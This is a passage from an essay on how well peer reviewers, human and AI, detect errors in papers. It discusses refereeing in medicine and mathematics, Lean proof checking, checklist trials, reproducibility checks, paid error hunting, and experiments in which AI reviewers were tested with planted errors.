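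The purpose of refereeing has changed so often that it is hard to accept its original purpose as the standard for judging reviewers today. If a journal now asks reviewers to check a trial's statistics, a reviewer who ignores the request can't use what the Royal Society wanted in 1831 as an excuse.

What people intend can also differ from what they ask for. In *Classical peer review*, Smith (2010) names four main objectives of review: selecting papers, improving them, detecting errors and detecting fraud. So at least one person in charge of the *BMJ* thought reviewers should catch errors. But Martyn's Socrates asks the editor, "Are you sure that your reviewers really know what you expect of them?" The editor, who has already admitted that hardly anyone trains reviewers, has no answer. If the reviewers didn't know, the *BMJ* failed to get what it wanted, but it would be unfair to blame that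 entirely on the reviewers.

Readers may rely on peer review for something that neither the founders nor the editors promised. Heesen and Bright observe that journalists commonly ask whether a result has been peer reviewed, and often treat a yes as enough to make it serious science. The journalists' readers, like the doctor who prescribes the nausea drug, can be misled even when the reviewer did everything the journal asked.

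The argument from purpose can therefore excuse an individual reviewer if the editor didn't ask for checking and the fault wasn't one that an ordinary reading should reveal. But it doesn't show that a low detection rate is harmless, which would require someone else to catch the errors before anyone relied on them.

The editor in Martyn's dialogue suggests that readers correct errors. The journal has about 100,000 subscribers, and some of them write in when it publishes a flawed paper. Socrates wonders why the editor then worries so much about one or two reviewers. But a correction on the letters page helps only people who see it, and some doctors will have acted on the paper by then. Readers also can't correct an error that is visible only in unpublished data.

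### Should journals review papers before publishing them?

The philosophers Heesen and Bright set aside what peer review was meant to do and ask whether it helps scientists produce knowledge efficiently. They count only benefits of that kind. On this approach, a practice that takes up a great deal of researchers' time has to produce enough of those benefits to justify that time.

Heesen and Bright argue that journals should abolish review before publication. Scientists would post papers online when they thought them ready, colleagues would comment, and journals would later review the posted papers and collect the good ones. Scientists would share results sooner and could decide for themselves which papers deserved attention. Heesen and Bright think little would be lost, because reviewers agree too rarely to sort papers by quality and hardly ever catch fraud. They accept that reviewers' comments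 can improve papers, but expect scientists to go on giving each other feedback without journals arranging it.

Heesen and Bright are less sure about two possible drawbacks. Unknown scientists might struggle to get noticed without a prestigious journal's approval. Outsiders would also lose a sign that at least one fairly disinterested expert had thought a paper worth publishing. Heesen and Bright reply that this sign may mainly produce overconfidence, and that approval after publication would be better informed. They admit that nobody has good evidence on how journalists would behave in the meantime.

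*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) objects that Heesen and Bright overlook three things: the cost of switching systems, ways in which review before publication may reduce bias, and the drawbacks of having many more published papers. The last seems the most serious for people outside a field. Lisa Wells, commenting on Smith's article, pointed out that an unreviewed archive contains both good and bad papers, and that readers need to know the subject to tell them apart. Most patients reading about the nausea trial don't know the subject. Abolishing review would stop it from falsely reassuring them, but it wouldn't give them a way to judge the trial.

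### Why a crowd can judge well and still miss an error

Heesen and Bright treat the loss of sorting as roughly neutral, but in a later paper with Marcus Arvan they argue that sorting would improve. That paper, *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (2022), starts from a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on whether a statement is true, its members make their mistakes independently, and on average each is more likely to be right than wrong. The larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. If each member is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 100 will be wrong about 38% of the time, not counting ties. With 100,000 people, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in ten billion.

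To apply this to peer review, Arvan and colleagues assume that researchers broadly share a standard of quality and judge papers better than chance. They say that anyone who trusts the current system already assumes both. Since more people could comment on a paper online than a journal would ask to review it, they conclude that a crowd would judge it better than the journal's reviewers.

They also suggest that Kravitz's results correspond to reviewers who are right barely more than half the time, which looks too pessimistic. In the simplest version of their model, half the papers are good and each reviewer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Kappa then equals (2*p* − 1)², so a kappa of 0.11 gives a *p* of about 0.67. Such reviewers are far from reliable, but clearly better than chance. The figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because reviewers who share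 a bias will agree even when they are wrong.

Muller (2025) attacks the jury argument on this point in *Crowd-sourced peer review*. In Muller's model, established researchers favour work consistent with their own. Adding voters cancels out random mistakes but reinforces a mistake that most of them share, so the probability that a truly revolutionary idea gets published falls towards zero as the crowd grows.

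Another limitation of the jury theorem is that it helps only if the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The average reviewer is more likely to miss a typical planted error than to notice it. The table compares a verdict that each reviewer gets right two-thirds of the time with a single error that each notices 29% of the time, assuming that reviewers act independently.

| Number of reviewers | Majority reaches the right verdict | Majority notices the fault | At least one notices the fault |
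|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 74% | 20% | 64% |
| 9 | 86% | 9% | 95% |

Adding reviewers makes a majority verdict more reliable. It also raises the chance that at least one reviewer has seen the fault, but lowers the chance that most of them have. An editor who averages opinions may therefore overlook the one report that identifies the fault, while an editor who reads each report for specific faults may catch it even if eight other reviewers liked the paper. Arvan and colleagues would publish every review as well as the average score, so a reader could in principle find the dissenting one.

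Judging a paper is therefore different from finding its errors. This lends some support to Greenhalgh's view that an error count is a poor measure of judgement, since reviewers could reach fairly good verdicts while missing most faults. It doesn't show that they would find those faults if asked.

An experiment could test whether reviewers miss errors mainly because editors ask for an overall judgement. If so, the same kind of reviewers, given the same paper, should find many more errors when they are asked to check for them. The increase should be largest for faults they can see or recompute from the manuscript, such as the nausea trial's p-value, and small or absent for faults hidden in data they don't have. A fair comparison would also give both groups the same time and count the objections that turn out to be wrong. If the detection rate stays near 30%, the instructions were not the main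 problem, and reviewers' skill or attention probably was.

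## Do mathematics referees check proofs?

Mathematics is a hard case for the view that reviewers only judge whether a paper is believable. Reviewers of the nausea trial never saw the spreadsheet with the copied patients, but mathematicians put their evidence in the paper. A referee with enough knowledge and time can verify a proof by reading it, apart from any earlier results it relies on. Editors also ask about correctness. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) lists three traditional questions for a referee: whether the result is new, whether it is correct and whether it is surprising.

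It is less clear how much work a referee should do to answer the second question. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines say that a referee must be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate, which doesn't require checking every step. Geist and colleagues also cite the mathematician Joseph Auslander, who writes that editors generally tell referees that correctness is the author's responsibility.

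### What referees read closely

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) gives the fullest account of what mathematics referees do. Greiffenhagen, a social scientist, interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight publishing staff, and collected 100 reports in which referees assessed proofs. Most of the journals were highly ranked, so the study is weaker evidence about lower-ranked ones.

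One editor said that referees would ideally check every line, but that in practice they recognise a standard technique and trust that it will work. Other editors wanted referees to be "pretty confident" in the result, or described the job as a "plausibility check". In their reports, some referees certified that everything was correct, while others admitted that they had not checked every detail but were comfortable with the overall argument.

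Referees told Greiffenhagen that they start with the outline of the proof and look for the steps the argument depends on. An expert often knows where these will be, having tried the problem before. One said they would open a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Referees read these passages very closely and skip steps they think they could prove themselves. They also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a theorem that seems too strong for the methods, or a passage where the author suddenly gives less detail. Another referee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

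So mathematics referees do check proofs, but they use plausibility to decide which parts to check. The interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper and sometimes 50 or more, whereas reviewers in other disciplines report spending two to six. Editors usually ask for only one full report because they don't want to take up a second person's time.

Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often they find a gap, a place where they can't see how one line follows from another. Authors leave some gaps deliberately, because a proof with every routine step written out would be unreadable. A referee who reports a gap may have found an error or may have missed something that other specialists consider obvious. The author can usually fill the gap.

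The best-known exception is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. One of the referees, Nick Katz, spent a summer checking each step of the manuscript and emailed Wiles questions almost daily. Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which he later repaired with Richard Taylor. Katz had missed the flaw when he heard Wiles present the proof in a lecture course, which suggests that finding errors depends on how people go through a proof as well as how much they know.

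Some disputes are never clearly resolved. One interviewee spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague. They didn't believe the proof, but they couldn't find a mistake in it.

### Can partial checking be reliable?

Greiffenhagen cites Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, who described similar habits. They compared a result with what they already knew, and the parts they checked in detail were mostly those that surprised them. Andersen argues that refereeing can still be reliable enough to justify relying on a single referee.

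A specialist refereeing a proof has good reason to concentrate on the difficult steps, because that is where earlier attempts failed. An error in a routine step is also more likely to be repairable, since mathematicians usually know several ways to do routine things. A referee who gave every line equal attention might have less time for the step on which the theorem depends.

But authors also check the steps they find difficult, so the mistakes that survive are likely to be in places that seemed obvious to the author, and these may seem obvious to the referee too. Referees also tend to trust well-known authors more, though mainly in those authors' own specialities. One editor warned about very good mathematicians who publish true statements with subtly wrong proofs.

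Zeilberger (2026) describes a mild example. Google DeepMind used AI to translate one of Zeilberger's papers into a form that a computer can check, which exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one). The lemma was true and the step was easy to fix. Zeilberger didn't blame the referees, and guessed that they had read the passage a bit too quickly because they believed the lemma. The case supports both sides, because the referees were right that the lemma was true but approved a faulty proof of it.

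Editors disagree about whether partial checking is acceptable. In 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and got 13 replies. The editors rated the importance of checking correctness at 4.5 out of 5, slightly below novelty (4.7) and above interest (4.3). Of the eleven who answered a question about how much referees should check, six wanted them to check all the proofs in detail and five wanted them to check some. One of the six added that they would be happy to find a referee who checked some.

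On average, the editors thought that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The figure was 61% at top journals and 43% at middle-ranking ones. These figures are the opinions of a few editors, not detection rates. None of these studies planted errors in proofs, so we can't say whether mathematicians find a larger share of errors than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did.

Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree, using data from one mathematics conference and seven in theoretical computer science, where most results are also theorems. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across these eight conferences. It averaged 0.13 for four comparison sets from neuroscience and information science.

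This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that the mathematicians were checking proofs. Conference referees get only three or four weeks, and organisers accept reports from people who say they did not check the details. Some of the agreement may come from shared taste.

A low kappa wouldn't show that referees had failed to check, either. Suppose that a fifth of papers have a fatal error and every referee catches it, but that referees decide about the other papers by tossing a coin. Two referees will then agree on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of papers. Each recommends accepting 40% overall, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. Kappa is

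(0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17.

Perfect error detection can therefore produce a kappa not much higher than the 0.11 that Kravitz and colleagues found at a medical journal.

### Importance before correctness

At top mathematics journals, editors reject many papers before anyone checks the proofs. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) describes how these journals began to split refereeing into two stages in the early 2000s. The editor first asks one or more experts, usually senior mathematicians, for a "quick opinion" on whether the results are important enough. One editor uses a standard email to ask for a view "assuming that all the proofs are correct and clearly written". The editor looks for someone to check the paper, often a younger mathematician with more time, only if the answer is favourable.

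A quick opinion is mainly about a paper's significance, which makes it nearly the reverse of soundness-only review. One editor expected people to look at the paper for one to five minutes, and another thought an expert could judge its significance in half an hour. Editors adopted quick opinions because submissions had grown much faster than the supply of willing experts, and because most of the papers they rejected were uninteresting rather than wrong.

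At some journals, editors have more or less decided by this stage to accept the paper if it is correct, and they estimated its chances of acceptance at 80–90%. At others, the chances are still below half, and the technical referee also judges the paper's importance. Greiffenhagen could not get statistics on this, so these are editors' impressions.

The first arrangement gives one person the job of checking whether the proof is right. Unlike a medical reviewer, who can reject a paper as unimportant, a technical referee can't answer the editor's question without looking at the argument. But the referee may still not check it carefully. Editors told Greiffenhagen that they sometimes received sketchy reports, or comments on only the first half of a paper, and often published the paper anyway because the author had already waited so long.

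Some editors also worried that quick opinions were superficial, because the most important idea in a technical paper may be deep in the details.

### What publication adds

Mathematicians often use published theorems in their own proofs without checking the theorems. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, cite a survey of 118 American mathematicians by Mejía-Ramos and Weber. In it, 72% agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it, which doesn't mean that they usually do so. More than half of the participants had never refereed a paper, and only 28% were faculty members.

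Dreher and Heinze surveyed a more experienced group, 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at a prestigious German research institute. They asked about four grounds for accepting a theorem. Checking the proof step by step got the most support, and publication in a refereed journal got the least. The other two were checking part of the proof and believing that enough other mathematicians had checked it. Full professors relied on journals less than postdocs did. People who had never refereed relied on journals more than experienced referees did, but only seven people in the sample had never refereed. The difference between professors and postdocs is better evidence, and it fits Rowley and Sbaffi's finding that people who had reviewed papers rated peer review lower than people who had only been authors did.

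Even so, most of Greiffenhagen's editors wanted to keep refereeing. One said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty", and almost all of them trusted a published paper more than one that its author had only posted online, though they did not regard publication as a guarantee. Some journals refuse to publish a proof that depends on a result no journal has accepted. Refereeing also means that someone other than the author has probably read the paper, which might not happen otherwise for many papers.

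Editors expected other mathematicians to find further errors when they tried to use a result. Authors often find the errors themselves. One interviewee withdrew a paper that the leading journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* had accepted, after finding a serious mistake in the page proofs. The referee had missed it. Someone else proved the theorem two years later.

This later checking is uneven. Mathematicians test important theorems many times, but an error in a paper that nobody uses can remain indefinitely. Errors in papers that people do use can also be found too late. One doctoral student was presenting a finished result when the supervisor saw that it couldn't be true. The student's own calculations were correct, but they relied on a published paper that was wrong.

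### Proofs checked in Lean

A computer can now check a proof line by line, which most referees don't do. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Writing formal proofs by hand was so laborious that few mathematicians did it for ordinary papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model.

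AI systems have also formalised some very difficult proofs. The company Math, Inc. gave its system only the paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, and the system produced about 120,000 lines of Lean code, according to Scientific American. In September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains that the model followed a 1995 account of the repaired proof by Wiles and Taylor. Lean has therefore checked every step of a version of the argument that took Katz a summer to referee.

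On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This is weak statistical evidence that Lean prevents errors, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, and a manuscript picked at random had a 55% chance of having no Lean code. The way Lean works is better evidence, because Lean will reject a formal proof if a wrong sign breaks a step, however plausible the step looks.

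Formalisation could also show how much referees miss. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the project that included Zeilberger's paper, is a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), puts the total at about 28,000 papers and reports that the records for 1,109 of them, or about 4%, mark a key claim as refuted. DeepMind warns that these papers may not be wrong, since the AI may have mistranslated them, and the project had not contacted the authors. By checking the list, mathematicians could learn how many errors referees missed in real papers, without having to plant any.

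### What Lean leaves to the referee

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement is what the paper claims. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an author accidentally defines a type of object so strictly that none exist, any claim about all such objects is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

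The formal statement may also cover only part of the paper. Xena counts 290 results in OpenAI's release with Lean code, and in around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A referee who checked only that the paper came with Lean code would have accepted the main theorem unchecked.

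An expert can read a short statement in minutes, but comparing a statement with the paper can take a lot of work when it depends on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. To be sure that the formal statement is right, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. In Xena's view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

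A referee also has to check that the code runs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Xena describes running out of memory while trying to check it, before Anthropic provided access to a much larger machine.

Lean therefore reduces what a referee has to verify, often from a whole proof to a statement and its definitions. Referees may be tempted to skim these too if they look plausible, but an error in them would be worse than a gap in a lemma, because Lean would have checked a proof of the wrong theorem.

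Editors also can't use Lean to judge whether a theorem is interesting, or whether its proof contains an idea that other mathematicians can use. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Journals already ask senior mathematicians to judge a paper's importance on the assumption that its proofs are correct. A Lean proof of the right statement would remove the need for that assumption, but editors would still need the mathematicians' opinion.

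## Do reviewers find more when checking is the assigned task?

A fair test would change only the reviewers' instructions, and studies of human reviewers have only come close to that. In 2026 researchers ran almost exactly this test on AI reviewers, because they could give the same model the same paper with different instructions. Both people and AI models found more when told specifically what to look for. How much more depended on how precise the assignment was, and for AI models the choice of model mattered even more.

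### Beginners with a checklist

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues compared ordinary review with review by beginners who had a checklist. They took 119 reports of randomised trials, as first submitted to the *BMJ*, *BMJ Open*, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and journals in the BMC series. They gave one manuscript and an online tool called COBPeer to each of 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial.

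The tool covers eight parts of the CONSORT reporting standard, such as randomisation, blinding and harms. For each part, the user marks whether the paper gives the details the tool lists. For a ninth item, the user checks the trial's primary outcome (the main result it set out to measure) against the public trial register to see whether the authors switched it. The beginners completed a training module first and had at most 30 minutes for the manuscript, although nobody timed them.

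Pairs of experts in systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many trials, decided which items each manuscript had reported incompletely. The beginners flagged 86% of these. The journals' reviewers had mentioned only 20%, even though a problem counted as mentioned if any first-round reviewer raised it. For switched outcomes, the beginners flagged 61% and the journals' reviewers 11%. Comparing a paper with the register was one of the tasks that reviewers had ranked near the bottom.

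The beginners also raised more false alarms, flagging 39% of the completely reported items, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers. The study's averages imply that roughly 40% of the CONSORT items were incomplete, or about three of the eight in a typical manuscript. A beginner would therefore have sent the editor between four and five queries per manuscript, nearly three of them justified. The journals' reviewers together would have raised fewer than two, with an average of about 0.6 justified.

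On these figures, the journals' reviewers were no more likely to comment on an item when information was missing (20%) than when it was complete (23%). This comparison may slightly understate how well they did, because they may have commented mostly on items that papers usually report well, or wanted more detail than the experts thought necessary.

The beginners had less experience, so greater skill can't explain why they did better. But unlike ordinary reviewers, they had training, a tool, one narrow job and a form that required an answer for every item. An ordinary reviewer who notices that a paper doesn't explain its blinding can decide not to mention it, whereas someone using COBPeer has to mark it as missing. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from what reviewers write down rather than what they notice. Training alone seems less likely to explain the gap, because it had helped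 the *BMJ*'s reviewers only a little.

The study also tested only a narrow kind of checking. The nausea trial paper openly describes the alternation, so a beginner could mark the method of allocation as fully described and move on. The checklist covers whether a paper reports its allocation method, not whether that method was random, and it wouldn't prompt anyone to recompute the p-value.

### A statistician with a checklist

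Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), tested whether an extra review of this kind improves the published paper. A senior statistician at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly journal in Barcelona, checked every paper that passed the first editorial decision against the reporting guideline for its type of study and wrote comments for the authors on whatever was missing. The statistician did not know which authors would receive the comments. Of the 92 papers that survived ordinary review, the researchers allocated 51 to the extra review and 41 to ordinary review alone.

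Each extra review took about 28 minutes of reading and 41 minutes of writing, and contained 13.5 suggestions on average. Three junior statisticians then scored the first and final versions of each paper on a five-point scale, without knowing which papers had received an extra review. Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers with the extra review and in 20% of the others. The average gain was modest, at 0.25 points after adjustment, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.54, so the main analysis can't rule out no effect. Four papers had received the extra review by mistake. When the researchers grouped papers by the reviews they had actually received, the gain was 0.33 points and statistically significant.

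Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than the ordinary reviewers'. Cobo and colleagues think this is because high standards are hard to meet once the research is over. An author can add a missing confidence interval but can't go back and collect data that nobody recorded.

This trial combined a new task with a new person, so either could have caused the improvement. The benefit was about the same whether or not the ordinary reviewers already included a statistician, so the extra review wasn't only filling a gap in expertise, which suggests that the task mattered.

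An earlier trial by the same team, which Cobo and colleagues summarise, tested the two measures separately. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts. Suggesting that the ordinary reviewers use reporting guidelines produced no benefit that the researchers detected. This is probably the most direct evidence on instructions to human reviewers, and it is discouraging for editors who hope that better instructions will fix the problem. However, reviewers can easily ignore a suggestion, especially if they give the journal's instructions little priority.

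### Rerunning the authors' code

Some journals no longer rely on reviewers for part of the checking. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, assigns it to a data editor. Under the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the data editor verifies the information that authors provide about their data and carries out reproducibility checks, which involve running a paper's programs on its data and comparing the output with the printed tables.

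According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, undergraduates do almost all of these checks after about 20 hours of training. By mid-2026, 201 of them had taken part. The lab had written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts since 2019, or 1.6 per manuscript. It now handles about 400 articles a year. Authors revise their files after a report, and most papers need no more than two rounds.

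The lab counts reports, not errors, and a report may concern only a missing file or unclear documentation, so we can't calculate a detection rate. But the arrangement shows that an organisation can verify computations routinely, and that much of the work doesn't need a specialist. The arrangement does need money from the association, which pays the students, and support from Cornell University, which contributes computing time and tuition waivers. The data editor expects the budget to be cut.

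A student who reran the nausea trial's analysis would see that the p-value was wrong. To find the copied patients, someone would also have to look for duplicates, because the false rows would reproduce the published averages exactly.

People still seem to be good at checking research. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report that teams assisted by AI assessed the reproducibility of social science better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without it.

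### Paying people to find errors

The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays specialists to look for mistakes in published papers, much as software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to people who find security flaws. In *ERЯOR*, the abstract of a talk, Elson, Hussey and colleagues write that science's existing safeguards, including peer review, "are not purposely designed to catch errors", and they think someone should be paid to look for them.

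The investigators examine highly cited papers along with their materials, data and code. They receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100) per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the seriousness of the errors they find. Authors receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if their paper has no errors or only minor ones. Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* quotes these rates from an article by Elson. Checking a paper with no errors therefore costs up to 1,500 francs, excluding administrative costs.

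The project began in February 2024 and planned about 100 reviews over four years. By July 2025 it had published four, according to the blog post *The ERROR project*, and one had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. Four papers are too few to estimate how common such errors are. The sample may also be skewed, because authors have to consent and those who doubt their results may be less likely to agree.

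The slow pace suggests this kind of checking will remain rare. It may still be worthwhile for a paper that hundreds of others build on. Elson and colleagues want to find out whether it is by comparing the cost of the reviews with the cost of leaving errors in place, such as grants awarded for work based on a mistaken result.

### One AI reviewer, three sets of instructions

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four kinds: mathematical errors, numerical errors, errors in claims about cited papers, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each altered copy contained at most four errors. The AI reviewers also received an unaltered copy of each paper, which let the researchers count false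 alarms.

The researchers gave four AI reviewers the same papers with three different prompts. The shortest prompt only asked for a referee report. The second, at 471 words, named the four kinds of error to look for and gave a brief example of each. The longest had nearly 6,000 words of instructions on how to check. Three of the reviewers were general AI models that read each paper once. The fourth was Claude Code, which is built on one of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, and can also open files, download papers and run programs.

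The table gives the detection rate for each prompt, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. The false-alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's objections to the unaltered papers that were clearly wrong.

| Field and reviewer | Asked for a report | Told what to look for | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% (1%) | 53% (19%) | 53% (5%) |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | 61% (9%) | 69% (17%) | 61% (3%) |
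| Astrophysics: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% (7%) | 21% (27%) | 37% (6%) |
| Astrophysics: Claude Code | 29% (7%) | 53% (17%) | 61% (4%) |
| Machine learning: Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% (6%) | 66% (11%) | 72% (12%) |
| Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | 64% (9%) | 76% (21%) | 81% (13%) |
| Machine learning: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% (4%) | 49% (21%) | 51% (23%) |
| Machine learning: Claude Code | 34% (7%) | 67% (12%) | 73% (7%) |

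Naming the kinds of error raised the detection rate for every reviewer in both fields. Since the model and the paper stayed the same, the reviewers must already have been capable of finding the additional errors when they wrote their ordinary reports.

The short list of errors also produced many more false alarms. In astrophysics, the full instructions brought false alarms back down to roughly their earlier level, usually without losing the extra detections. In machine learning, the full instructions reduced false alarms for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, but not for the other two. So a reviewer who knows only what to look for may see errors that aren't there, and detailed guidance on how to check can help prevent this.

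When the researchers asked Claude Code only for a referee report on an astrophysics paper, it read the paper and replied without running any programs. With the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 substantial programs across the astrophysics reviews, mostly to test calculations. When asked only for a report, it did worse than the plain Claude model, so having tools didn't help until the instructions called for checking.

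The extra checking lengthened Claude Code's reviews from 1.4 minutes to 8.7 and raised their cost from about $0.33 to $1.73 per paper. The instruction therefore worked partly by making the reviewer spend longer, and a human reviewing papers in a free evening might not respond the same way.

Even with the full instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited astrophysics paper to see whether it supported the claim, although it could have. It found 27% of the citation errors in that field. Skepthical, the system Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to open the cited papers it checks, and it found 47%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned enough of the literature to recognise a false claim. Human reviewers may behave similarly, with few requesting data when a journal merely allows it.

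A model's ability mattered at least as much as its instructions. Given the same request for a report, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points. GPT-5.5 found more errors when asked only for a report than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with 6,000 words of guidance.

AI models also classified which errors each review had mentioned. As a check, one of the researchers did the same by hand for one paper and agreed with the AI panel in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel had credited a review with catching an error it hadn't mentioned. These detection rates also aren't directly comparable with those of human reviewers in the medical experiments, because the papers were different and the mildest errors here included typos.

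### Errors that reached the log but not the review

Experiments on people can rarely show whether a reviewer missed an error or noticed it and left it out of the review. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built an AI reviewer that logs a paper's claims as it reads, marks each as supported, weak or invalid as it finds more evidence, and then writes a review based on the log.

The researchers tested ProReviewer on 115 papers, each with one planted error in its reasoning. Its finished reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems. The researchers then examined samples of the errors it had missed. Where the planted error was a conclusion altered so that it no longer matched the results, ProReviewer had recorded the problem in its log in 44% of the missed cases. In one example, it marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion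 overstated the results, but the only problems it listed in the review were missing comparisons and too few experiments.

For these altered conclusions, the finished reviews had a detection rate of 27%. If the sample is representative, the log had caught another 44% of the remaining 73%, and the total it had noticed was

0.27 + 0.44 × 0.73 ≈ 0.59.

So ProReviewer detected more than half of these errors but reported about a quarter. This supports Greenhalgh's complaint that counting the errors in a report underestimates how many the reviewer noticed, though only by analogy, since ProReviewer isn't a person. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of error. When someone had changed a number in a results table, about half the misses occurred because ProReviewer never compared the text with the altered number.

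The way Fang and colleagues trained the system may explain some of the omissions. They rewarded it for reviews that were complete, technically detailed and tied to specific parts of the paper, and for scores close to those of human reviewers, but not directly for finding errors. Two other systems, which they built on the same underlying model and trained to imitate human reviews, found only 2% and 5% of the planted errors. A system that learns to write like a conference reviewer may also learn to make the same omissions.

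An editor could ask for the log as well as the review, but would then have to deal with the log's mistakes. Two experts checked the log entries that ProReviewer had cited in its reviews and found that 13% misrepresented the paper, often because ProReviewer had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table.

### What better systems still miss

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The first set of errors was so obvious that the AI models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. The best single system, GPT-5.5, then found 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times did not uncover more errors, but combining different models did.

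The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the preregistration (a public plan of the study made in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and published the one that worked.

COBPeer's beginners often found faults of this kind. Omissions are hard to notice while reading a fluent paper, but much easier to notice when using a form that lists what should be there. An AI system using the same checklist might well find them too.

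AI reviewers are also improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well AI systems find errors in evaluations of public policy when finding errors is their only job. The best systems found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and about 83% by February 2026. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Ability no longer seems to be much of a limit for errors of the kind in that test. However, the researchers measured the share of valid objections for an earlier model, so there is no false-alarm rate to go with the 99%.

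### What the assignment buys and what it costs

The three general AI models missed an average of 64% of the errors in astrophysics and 60% in machine learning when asked only for a report. Telling them what to look for cut those misses by about a sixth in astrophysics and two-fifths in machine learning. The full instructions cut Claude Code's misses by a little under half in astrophysics and a little under three-fifths in machine learning. In the COBPeer study, the share of incomplete items that reviewers missed fell from 80% to 14%, a drop of about four-fifths, although different people did the two kinds of review.

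These studies used different papers and errors, so the comparison is rough, but the gains seem to grow as the assignment becomes more specific and harder to skip. Suggesting a guideline to human reviewers had no measurable effect, naming types of error helped AI models, and requiring an answer to each item helped beginners a great deal. A substantial share of missed errors, especially omissions and faulty calculations, is therefore due to asking reviewers only for a general report, but even reviewers with detailed instructions missed some errors.

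Checking costs vary enormously.

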